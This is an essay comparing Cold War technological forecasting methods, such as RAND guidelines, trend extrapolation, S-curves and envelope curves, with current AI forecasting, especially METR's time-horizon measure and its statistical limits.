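# Cold War technology forecasting and AI forecasting: shared methods and lessons

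## Technological forecasting from 1945 to the 1970s, and AI forecasting today

Technological forecasting is the practice of predicting the performance, timing or spread of technologies by openly stated methods. It formed in the United States after 1945, largely in and around the Air Force, and by 1970 it had a textbook, a journal and users in corporate planning offices. AI forecasting is much younger. A handful of research groups, most founded after 2015, estimate how fast AI systems are improving and when they will reach particular abilities. Like the Cold War forecasters, these groups draw trend lines, survey panels of experts and write scenarios. They may have learned these methods from the older field, or arrived at them without knowing it existed.

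### Why the Air Force wanted forecasts

Gorn (1994), in *Prophecy Fulfilled*, dates the beginning to September 1944, when General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, met Theodore von Kármán, a Hungarian-born aerodynamicist at the California Institute of Technology, in a car parked at the end of a runway at La Guardia Field, New York. Arnold asked him to gather a group of scientists and look decades ahead. He expected the researchers who had transformed the air war to go home once it ended, and doubted that the next enemy would leave time to call them back. Arnold wrote that next time "the United States will be the first target," since the aggressors in both world wars had tried to keep the country neutral and had ended up fighting it.

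Von Kármán's group included 33 academic colleagues, according to Gorn's *Harnessing the Genie* (1988). After about a year of study, during which some members visited captured German laboratories, the group delivered *Toward New Horizons* (1945), fourteen volumes on subjects such as high-speed aerodynamics and heat-resistant materials. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) calls it arguably the start of modern technology forecasting. The group used an old forecasting method, in which eminent people confer and write down what they think is likely.

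Fear of surprise attack was one motive for forecasting. Another, according to Rejeski and Olson in *Has Futurism Failed?*, was that weapons took so long to develop that planners had to judge what an enemy would be able to do decades later, when the weapons would be in service. To meet this need, the Air Force created RAND (short for "research and development"), a think tank whose duties included forecasting. RAND's best-known contribution is the Delphi panel, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

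The Air Force returned to von Kármán's idea roughly once a decade, in 1957–58, 1964, 1975 and 1986. The 1964 exercise, Project Forecast, drew on 26 universities, 70 industrial corporations and dozens of government bodies. But Gorn finds that over the series, independent scientists steadily lost influence to military scientists and engineers. Von Kármán had wanted outsiders for their fresh and disinterested views.

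### From expert opinion to stated methods

Eminent people can make badly wrong forecasts. In 1956, a year before Sputnik, Britain's Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge." Joseph Martino, an Air Force major who became one of the field's main textbook writers, tells the story in *Forecasting the Progress of Technology* (1969). He concludes that experts still forecast better than non-experts, and that an expert's hunch may be the best forecast available. But nobody else can check a hunch. Martino quotes Ralph Lenz, a pioneer of Air Force forecasting, who complained that intuitive forecasting is "impossible to teach, expensive to learn, and excludes any process of review."

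Lenz's 1959 master's thesis at MIT, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*, defined technological forecasting as predicting the invention, characteristics, dimensions or performance of a useful machine. It called for methods with "explicitness, quantitative expression, reproducibility of results, and derivation on a logical basis." A second forecaster with the same data should be able to repeat the work. Lenz's definition does not require the forecaster to say how a machine will reach the predicted performance. A forecast may even exceed the physical limits of every existing device, if the forecaster expects someone to have invented a different one by then.

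The literature on technological forecasting grew quickly in the 1960s. *Technological Forecasting in Perspective*, a 1966 article in *Management Science*, observed that government and industrial leaders were using the term more and more but hardly agreed on what it meant. In 1967 Erich Jantsch surveyed the field for the OECD, the organization of industrialized countries, in a 401-page book with the same main title and a bibliography of more than fifty pages. Robert Ayres's textbook, *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning*, followed in 1969. The journal *Technological Forecasting* was in its first volume that year and is still published, now as *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

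Confidence in forecasting fell during the 1970s, partly because its champions had promised so much. Olaf Helmer of RAND claimed in 1967 that a theory of prediction would let people handle social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry." Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, describes the reaction that began in the late 1960s, when critics rejected the nuclear strategists' predictions and insisted that people should imagine and choose the future. Rejeski and Olson note that the Pentagon's quantitative methods worked poorly on urban problems, that automation never brought the expected leisure society, and that some forecasters promised endless growth while others promised ecological collapse. Many predictions also fit the forecasters' own politics suspiciously well. But Rejeski and Olson put the peak of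 the wider American futures movement at 1980, so public interest was still rising as the criticism accumulated. Forecasting methods also remained in use. According to the National Research Council, growing numbers of companies took up forecasting through the 1960s and 1970s. A 1980 review, *Technological Forecasting—An Overview*, reports that trend extrapolation was still widely used, although some other techniques had not fulfilled their promise. Forecasting mainly lost prestige, as fewer people believed it was turning into a science.

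### Who forecasts AI today

Epoch AI, a research institute, supplies much of the data used in AI forecasting. It keeps public databases of AI models, with estimates of each model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), and tracks scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. It also combines many benchmarks into a capability index that ranks models on a single scale. Cold War technology forecasters badly lacked such records. The National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971) concluded that forecasters had adequate methods but often could not find reliable measurements over time, even for mature technologies. It urged the Department of Defense to study how to collect them.

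METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known trend line in AI forecasting. It tests models on tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. From the results, METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete 50% of the time.

Other groups collect judgments. AI Impacts has run several surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, asks panels of AI experts and of people with a record of accurate forecasting to estimate probabilities. On Metaculus, an online platform, anyone can enter a probability or a range of dates for a precisely worded question. The site combines the entries into a running forecast and scores the forecasters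 once the answer is known.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a dated narrative of how AI might come to automate its own development. It also builds timeline models, computer simulations that turn assumptions about compute, algorithmic progress and the automation of research into a spread of possible dates. ("Algorithmic progress" means better methods, which get the same ability out of less compute.)

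Lenz and Martino worked for an organization that could pay for the machines they predicted. Most of today's AI forecasting groups, by contrast, are nonprofits that publish for the public, including the companies whose products they forecast. They may persuade a government or a laboratory, but they have no research budget to direct toward the outcomes they predict.

### Exponential growth, logarithmic scales and S-curves

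Both communities rely on a small amount of mathematics. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at y₀ and doubles every D years, then after t years it has reached

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/D)

With D equal to one year, ten years bring growth of 1,024 times and twenty years more than a million times. An ordinary chart shows this badly, because the early years lie flat along the bottom and the last few leave the page. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula shows the effect:

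log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + t/D

This is a straight line with slope 1/D, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A straight line is easy to extend, and Martino accepted an "eyeball" fit with a straightedge as one way to do it.

Exponential trends are also easy to extend too far. The National Materials Advisory Board committee used US spending on research and development as a warning. If the exponential trend of the mid-1960s had continued, that spending would have exceeded the gross national product well before 2000. The committee wrote that most measures of performance do grow exponentially, but only for a limited period.

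The usual picture of what happens afterward is the S-curve: slow start, rapid rise, leveling off. Martino borrowed it from biology, where a population grows until it runs short of food, and thought the comparison had a real basis. A technology improves through many separate advances. Early obstacles hold it back, their removal lets it climb, and in the end it meets some natural limit on that class of device. The committee's version needs the starting level, the initial rate of growth, the limit and the time. The logistic function, the commonest S-curve, combines them as follows, with L for the limit and k for the initial growth rate:

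y(t) = L / (1 + ((L − y₀)/y₀) × e^(−kt))

While y is far below L, growth is nearly exponential, with a doubling time of 0.693/k. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double every year. One has no limit, and the others have limits of 10,000 and 1,000.

| Years elapsed | No limit | Limit of 10,000 | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
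| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years the three differ by about three percent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. Ten years later the largest is more than thirty times the smallest. A forecaster who has only the first five years of data cannot determine the limit from the curve. Martino himself raised this objection to the method, noting that the points at which growth takes off or slows down often become visible only in retrospect. The forecaster has to base the limit on something else, such as the speed of light or the fact that no lamp can be more than 100 percent efficient. The Board's committee also warned against the opposite mistake of imposing a limit that turns out to be temporary or imaginary.

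This matters for AI because few measures of AI performance have a physical limit. Benchmark scores stop at 100 percent, but a model with a perfect score may keep improving in ways the test can't measure. One way around this is to plot the best performance across a succession of devices, rather than follow a single device. The result is called an envelope curve.

S-curves also describe how one technology displaces another. The quantity being forecast is the newer technology's share of total use, which has a limit of 1, so the forecaster needs only the early rate of takeover and the year in which the share will pass one half. The committee's example was the diesel locomotive replacing steam. The standard formula is named after the committee's chairman, Robert Pry, and one of its members, John Fisher. The method assumes that a substitution, once under way, will run to completion.

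### Exploratory and normative forecasts

An exploratory forecast starts from the present and estimates what will happen. A normative forecast starts from a goal and works backward to what must happen to reach it. For example, jet engine designers had long wanted more thrust per pound of weight. An exploratory forecast would extend the historical trend in that ratio to 1980. A normative forecast would start with an aircraft that needs a certain ratio by 1980, then determine which alloys and operating temperatures the engine would require, what they would cost, and which route to them was most likely to succeed. The National Materials Advisory Board committee treated the two as stages of one planning process, with the exploratory forecast first, but complained that experts habitually mixed them and confused everyone else. By then the distinction was established enough that Roberts (1969), at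 MIT, had published a critical appraisal of it, *Exploratory and normative technological forecasting*.

METR's trend line and the surveys of AI researchers are exploratory. A plan setting out the chips and power stations that a company needs for a training run of a given size in 2030 would be normative. In practice, a forecast can change from one type to the other without anyone rewriting it. The committee recalled that the Air Force had believed von Kármán's forecast, paid for the research it described, and so helped to make it come true. The committee rightly counted this as a success for forecasting, though a forecast that brings about its own fulfillment is poor evidence of its author's ability to predict.

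### Inheritance or reinvention

An old method and a newer one that resembles it can stand in any of three relations.

In cited inheritance, the newer author takes a method from earlier work and acknowledges it. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* is a present-day example. Lafond, who works at Oxford on statistical models of how technologies improve, begins with a short history of technological forecasting and lists Ayres, Jantsch and Martino among the references. The list also includes *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a report on one of the AI Impacts surveys, so at least one researcher knows of both literatures. The best evidence of cited inheritance is a reference to a particular older work at the point where the author explains the method. A reference in an introduction is weaker evidence, since authors sometimes build a method first and look for precedents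 afterward.

In uncited inheritance, a method descends from the older field, but the author does not say so and may not know. The author could have learned it from a teacher, a piece of software or a later book. Even careful citation can miss an earlier source. The National Research Council credits its definition of technology forecasting to a 1969 work by Martino, whose article of that year quotes nearly the same words from Lenz. To show uncited inheritance, an investigator needs evidence of how the method reached the author, such as an acknowledgment, a course the author took, or an intermediate source that cites the old work. Shared details also help if they are arbitrary. If two groups run the same unusual sequence of questionnaire rounds under the same name, they almost certainly have a common source. Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale doesn't show a common source, because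 any student of statistics might do it, and anyone in computing knows the practice from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate.

Independent reinvention means that the newer author arrived at the method without knowing the earlier version. A missing citation is equally consistent with reinvention and with uncited inheritance. Stronger evidence is a record of another origin, such as early drafts, an interview, or a derivation that clearly starts from another discipline like psychological testing. A group that makes a mistake the old textbooks describe at length has probably not read them, although forecasters in the 1970s had the textbooks and still made some of those mistakes.

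## Extrapolating one measure of performance: Air Force trend charts and METR's time horizon

The simplest way to forecast a technology is to choose one measure of its performance, plot it over time and extend the line. Ralph Lenz did this at Wright Field, the Air Force's engineering center in Ohio. His best-known chart plotted the top speeds of combat and transport aircraft together. Transports reached each speed some years after combat aircraft did, so Lenz could use the speeds of combat aircraft already flying to forecast those of future transports. METR's time horizon chart has the same form, but its vertical axis shows the length of a software task instead of a speed.

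### What RAND asked of a performance measure

Extending a trend line is easier than choosing what to plot. Two RAND analysts, Novick and Pardee (1969), wrote guidelines for that choice in *Reducing Lead-Time Through Improved Technological Forecasting*. They wanted to shorten the years between the idea for a weapon and its delivery, and thought vague forecasts contributed to the delay. They assumed that most technical improvements build step by step on earlier ones and that breakthroughs are rare. Without this assumption, past measurements would be a poor guide to future ones. As examples, they reprinted two Wright Field charts, one of electric propulsion and the other of heat-protective materials.

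A good measure, in their account, is comprehensive, capturing most of the progress in its field. They preferred a single number and allowed three or four at most. The measure should also have operational significance, like range, speed and payload, which users of the equipment need directly. It should be easy to determine, whether by simulation, small-scale tests or full trials. The forecaster should check its accuracy, at least informally and if possible with statistics.

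Last, the forecaster should know how the measure depends on other measures. Engine designers, for example, can trade long life for high acceleration, so a chart of acceleration alone might rise because designers had accepted shorter engine life. Novick and Pardee called these interdependencies the most vexing problem in forecasting and did not claim to solve it. The forecaster could describe the relationship in words, plot the related measures side by side under shared assumptions, combine them with simple weights, or work out the exact relationship.

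They also insisted that every chart be labeled with the stage of development it plots. A technology can be said to arrive when a calculation shows that it breaks no physical law, when a small test succeeds, when a prototype works, or when a factory delivers the first units, and years can separate these events. They usually recommended plotting the point at which enough full-scale tests have shown that the approach works, since engineers can then design it into a larger system. They also wanted forecasters to record any change in their definition of a field, so that later readers could tell progress from redefinition.

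Few forecasters of the time showed their uncertainty. Novick and Pardee suggested showing it with high, middle and low lines, shaded bands, or branches labeled with events such as "serious difficulties" in a particular component. They drafted a form on which an expert would mark the likelihood of meeting the projection, beating it by 25 percent and falling short by 25 percent. The expert would also say what would happen if funding doubled every year or fell by half. Novick and Pardee valued these "what if" answers more than elaborate probabilities, which might look more precise than they were.

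### How METR measures a time horizon

Aircraft speed has a natural unit, but the ability of an AI model does not. Novick and Pardee had faced this problem in what they called the soft sciences. For a project in the life sciences, they proposed plotting how long a trained animal could cope with weightlessness. METR also chose a duration. Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* in March 2025, and later revised the paper to include o3, which OpenAI released that April.

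The revised version uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are short tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, that take a person between one and thirty seconds. Another 97, mostly in software, take from one minute to thirty hours. One of these, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes about nine minutes. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A program scores every task.

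To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale) of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

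Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times. From its successes and failures, METR fits a curve for the probability p that the model completes a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the logistic function again, but here it describes how success falls as tasks get longer rather than how growth levels off over time. β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues adapted the procedure from item response theory, a branch of psychological testing that estimates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions they can answer.

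Because the curve slopes gently, a model with a two-hour horizon can fail at shorter tasks and complete longer ones. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the two-hour model's 80% horizon is five times shorter, or 24 minutes, these two points give a β of about 0.86, and the formula predicts that the model will complete about 12% of twenty-hour tasks.

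Finally, METR plotted each model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against the model's announcement date and fitted a straight line. The line was fitted to twelve models, each among the most capable of its day, from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, with 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated this range by randomly resampling their tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. Extending the line gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

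### Why the doubling times disagree

Even in the original data, o3 lay further above the trend line than chance would easily explain, a hint that growth was speeding up. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

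A comparison of the two rates can start in March 2025, when the best model METR had measured, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. November 2026 came twenty months later.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026, starting from one hour |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours |
| 4.2 months | 2^(20/4.2) ≈ 27 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2^(20/3.6) ≈ 47 hours |

Growth was much faster than the original trend. But the rise from one hour to 27 hours implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months, and a steady doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced a far higher figure. The 3.6-month rate may apply only to the later part of the period. The one-hour and 27-hour measurements may also not be comparable, because METR used different tasks for each.

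Changing the tasks can change the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January update that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. When METR measured the same 14 models again, mostly on the revised set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different spread of difficulty and so produced a slightly different trend.

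A shift of that size between the March 2025 and November 2026 tasks would change the estimated doubling time. If the new tasks understate horizons by a factor of 1.5 relative to the old ones, the true growth was from one hour to about 40 hours, and the doubling time was 3.7 months. If they overstate horizons by the same factor, the doubling time was 4.8 months. The best remedy is to test the same models on both sets of tasks, as METR did in January, though it could cover only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the older ones.

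A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has the same problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that her median guess in January was that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra decided the forecast was much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is very close to her original guess, but she was forecasting results on the old tasks, so it is hard to say how good the forecast was.

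If the newer figures are right, the time horizon would reach a working month around September 2027, about nine months before the earliest date in the original paper's range. Getting there from 27 hours takes about 2.6 more doublings, at 3.6 months each.

### How fast forecast errors grow

That calculation treats the doubling time as known and fixed. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond asked how wrong such forecasts usually are. They studied costs, which fall exponentially for many technologies, but the same mathematics applies to a measure that rises exponentially.

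Let y be the logarithm of the quantity. The usual approach fits a straight line and treats each departure from it as a passing disturbance. In symbols, with μ for the yearly rate of change and e for the disturbance:

y(t) = y₀ + μt + e(t)

Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here n(t) is a random shock, and each year starts from wherever the last one ended. Suppose a fire at a factory sets an industry back by a year. In the straight-line model, the industry should be back on trend the next year, but in the random walk it resumes its usual rate of progress from the lower position and doesn't make up the lost year.

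To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds τ times the average yearly change. Two things can go wrong. New shocks pile up along the way, and the estimated average may differ from the true rate, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. If m is the number of yearly changes in the record and K the estimated standard deviation (the typical size) of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is

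E[(error/K)²] = ((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

In the last bracket, the τ term comes from the accumulating shocks and the τ²/m term from the uncertain growth rate. The factor in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate K. The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 20 yearly changes |
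|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.1 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each possible past date, they made a forecast from the five latest yearly changes and compared it with what followed. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew much as the theory predicts, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for correlation between shocks in neighboring years. But they had first dropped 13 other technologies, including nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so real forecasts would probably have done worse.

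The time horizon data from 2019 to 2025 provide about six yearly changes, and there is no settled value of K for them. In Farmer and Lafond's sample, however, the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks. DNA sequencing, the fastest, had a K of 0.83, and the time horizon has grown faster than sequencing costs fell. With that K and six yearly changes, the typical error two years ahead is a factor of nearly six in either direction. A forecast of 100 hours would be compatible with 17 hours or almost 600. At a seven-month doubling time, that is equivalent to being about a year and a half early or late.

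That range may be too wide. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a commentary on METR's data, describes the trend line as strikingly clear, so the yearly shocks may be smaller than those of DNA sequencing. But testing more models each year would not narrow the range much. With quarterly data, m and τ both become four times larger while the variance of each shock becomes four times smaller, so the shocks and the growth rate contribute as much error as before. Only the correction for estimating K improves. The number of years the record covers matters more. When a forecast extends as far ahead as the record reaches back, the uncertain growth rate contributes as much to the squared error as all the future shocks together, and beyond that point it contributes more. For the fast trend since 2023, that point is less than four years away.

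METR's range of 166 to 240 days does not include this kind of error. It comes from a straight-line fit and shows how much the slope depends on the choice of tasks and on luck in the test runs. Kwa and colleagues do say that the trend itself may change.

Growth might also level off. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results and answers to common questions, says METR does not fit an S-curve because the data show no slowdown and because early data cannot determine the limit, an objection Martino also raised. That objection is a good reason not to specify a limit, but it is not evidence that no limit exists.

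### The time horizon by RAND's criteria

Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." The timeline models behind *AI 2027* also draw on the benchmark. This influence is a reason to ask how Novick and Pardee would have judged it.

The time horizon does worst on comprehensiveness, because nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR responds that other fields show similar growth from different starting points. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but rising about as fast. The horizon for self-driving grew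 more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. These results support exponential growth more than any particular rate, and they come mostly from tests whose answers a program can check.

Work that calls for judgment may be different. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update included some such tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR deserves credit for adding these tasks, but it will need several years of results before it can identify a trend.

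METR's time horizon only partly meets the test of operational significance. Hours of skilled work mean more to most readers than a percentage on a test, but they are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times are also new to the project, so their two hours do not correspond to two hours of an experienced employee's day. When Kwa and colleagues took some real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times.

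*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between METR's time-horizon chart and real work is large and growing. Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their internal use of AI with time horizons estimated for the same models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam estimated the horizons by converting scores on a capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR's own evidence also suggests a gap. The models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

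METR can reply that the time horizon's growth rate matters more than its level. Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved about as fast on the messier half of their tasks as on the tidier half. If real work lags by a constant factor, the trend still holds, but the forecast dates move later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of roughly three years if each doubling takes seven months and a year and a half if it takes 3.6 months. Naam disputes that the factor is constant, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data is too little to settle this, but a few more years of it could overturn METR's reply.

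Measuring the time horizon was fairly easy at first but has become harder as models have improved. Testing one model takes METR at least one to two weeks. Timing people on the tasks takes more work, because a thirty-hour task occupies a skilled person for most of a week and the person may fail. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 set, METR had human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the early task set also had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained its model on such contests could lengthen the measured horizon without making the model better at much else.

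A single estimate of a model's time horizon is imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. The slope of the trend is more reliable, because a task set that is too easy tends to raise every model's horizon together. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a tenfold error in every horizon would move the predicted dates by only about two years. An independent reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including the failed attempts that METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remained untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would understate the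 difficulty of those tasks, and the slope would be wrong too.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raise a deeper problem with the slope. The time a task takes a person is only a stand-in for how hard it is for an AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they estimated the difficulty for AI directly and compared it with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the easier range between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years probably came from using human time to measure difficulty. Above thirty minutes the relationship was close to a straight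 line, so this can't explain the growth since.

The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* extends the complaint to AI benchmarks. It argues that scores may show which model is better but not how much better, and that we can't clearly say how fast models are improving unless equal steps on the vertical axis represent equal improvements. This is less of a problem for time horizons than for most benchmark scores because an hour is a real unit, but what a doubling of hours means for ability is still uncertain.

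The interdependence of reliability and task length is the closest parallel to that of engine life and acceleration. METR plots the 50% and 80% horizons separately, one of the remedies Novick and Pardee proposed, and finds that they double at nearly the same rate. Many uses would need 99% reliability, but METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar but has not shown this. The horizon also depends on the software that connects a model to its tools. When METR switched this software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's fell from 9 to 6, though some of the change was chance.

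METR explicitly dates each model by its developer's public announcement, which is closest to the delivery of first production units on Novick and Pardee's list. The developer may have had the model running for months by then, and its customers may need years to make money from it. Under the 1969 guidelines, a trend chart should also have branches showing what would happen if funding changed. METR's chart has a shaded band for measurement error but no such branches, so it doesn't show how much the trend would change if AI companies spent half as much.

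## Envelope curves, compute trends and combined capability indices

A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the speed of propeller aircraft in 1940 would have predicted a plateau. The prediction would have held for propeller aircraft but not for aircraft in general, because jets were soon faster. An envelope curve avoids this mistake by tracking a function, such as traveling fast, across all the devices that perform it. AI forecasters face a similar problem when models reach the top of a benchmark or a training method stops producing large gains.

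### How an envelope curve works

Robert Ayres, whose 1969 textbook helped establish the field, was the best-known advocate of the envelope curve. Each type of device improves along an S-curve toward its own limit. Users still want better performance, so engineers develop another type with a higher limit, and it overtakes the old one. The forecaster plots all the S-curves on one chart, draws the envelope that touches their tops, and extends it instead of any single S-curve. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 survey written for NATO, Hetman added that the newer system usually takes over before the older one reaches its limit. He also noted that the envelope was a straight line on a logarithmic scale in many published examples.

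Three hypothetical devices show how curves that level off can add up to exponential growth. Each follows L / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/3)), where t is the year, L is the device's limit and m is the year it reaches half that limit. The limits are 10, 100 and 1,000, and the halfway years are 10, 20 and 30.

| Year | First device | Second device | Third device | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
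| 20 | 10 | 50 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 10 | 97 | 500 | 500 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 966 | 966 |

From year 10 to year 30, the best available performance grows tenfold per decade. In this example nobody invents a fourth device, so performance reaches only 966 in year 40. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would predict 5,000.

### A forecast of aircraft speed

Hetman reprinted a chart of the top speeds of US combat aircraft. The series was already an envelope of two technologies, piston engines and jets. Besides an exponential trend, the chart has an S-curve that levels off at orbital velocity, 17,400 miles per hour, which it labels a natural limit. With speed y in miles per hour and x in decades since 1920, the formula printed on the chart is

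y = 17,400 / (1 + 140 × e^(−0.652x))

The formula fits the early record well. For 1960 it gives about 1,540 miles per hour, and an F-106 interceptor had set a world record of 1,526 in December 1959. Its later values were much too high. It gives about 3,750 for 1976, but the jet speed record that an SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft set that year, which still stands, is 2,193 miles per hour. For 2000 it gives 9,900. The F-35, which entered American service in 2015, flies at about 1.6 times the speed of sound and is slower than the F-106.

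Combat aircraft speeds leveled off at about an eighth of orbital velocity, which was a real limit, because air forces stopped paying for more speed. Missiles could outrun any aircraft, and flying faster took fuel, range and heat-resistant materials that designers preferred to use for other things. Faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, reached 4,520 miles per hour in 1967, though a bomber had to carry it aloft and its fuel lasted only a minute or two.

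A second chart in Hetman's survey shows a full envelope of vehicle speeds since 1750, from express trains and automobiles through aircraft, missiles and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft that nobody had built. No nuclear rocket has flown since. Apollo crews returned from the moon at nearly 25,000 miles per hour in 1969, and people have not traveled much faster. NASA's Parker Solar Probe, however, reached 430,000 miles per hour in 2024 by falling toward the sun. Whether the envelope kept rising depends on whether it tracks the speed of people or of any object, which is unclear because the chart includes both trains and missiles.

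### Objections to the method

The most obvious objection is that the forecaster assumes a successor that does not yet exist whenever the curve passes the limit of today's best device. Defenders replied that this was the method's purpose, because demand for a function attracts money and inventors, and someone looking only at existing devices will always forecast stagnation. For the same reason, Lenz had defined technological forecasting to allow forecasts that exceed the limits of every known machine. Hetman reported that most authors thought the technique particularly suitable for forecasting technology, and that some believed it could reveal coming breakthroughs. The second claim goes too far, because a research manager can use an envelope to see how good the next device must be, and by what date, to stay on trend, but not to learn whether anyone will find that device.

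Critics could also object that the charts include only winners. Failed contenders can be left off a chart of the best available performance because they do not lower it. But forecasters also choose which functions to plot, and they tend to choose those that have improved for a long time. Farmer and Lafond's test of cost forecasts had the same weakness, since they dropped the technologies that had shown no improvement. The older field may have selected its examples in a similar way. Hetman doubted that the method was progressing because the literature had been using the same examples of envelope curves for a decade.

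The method also doesn't explain why trends continue. Hetman described its basis as a kind of inertia in technological development, which only gives the regularity a name. Hetman advised analysts using trend extrapolation in general to "get behind the trend", find the main factors that produced it and treat a change in any of them as a warning. One such factor for aircraft speed was the military value of flying faster, and an analyst who had watched it would have seen the change coming by the mid-1960s.

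Finally, the envelope itself may level off. Hetman expected it to turn into a logistic curve in the long run. If it does, the envelope only postpones the problem it was meant to solve, because the forecaster still has to guess a limit from data that do not show it.

### Training compute as an envelope

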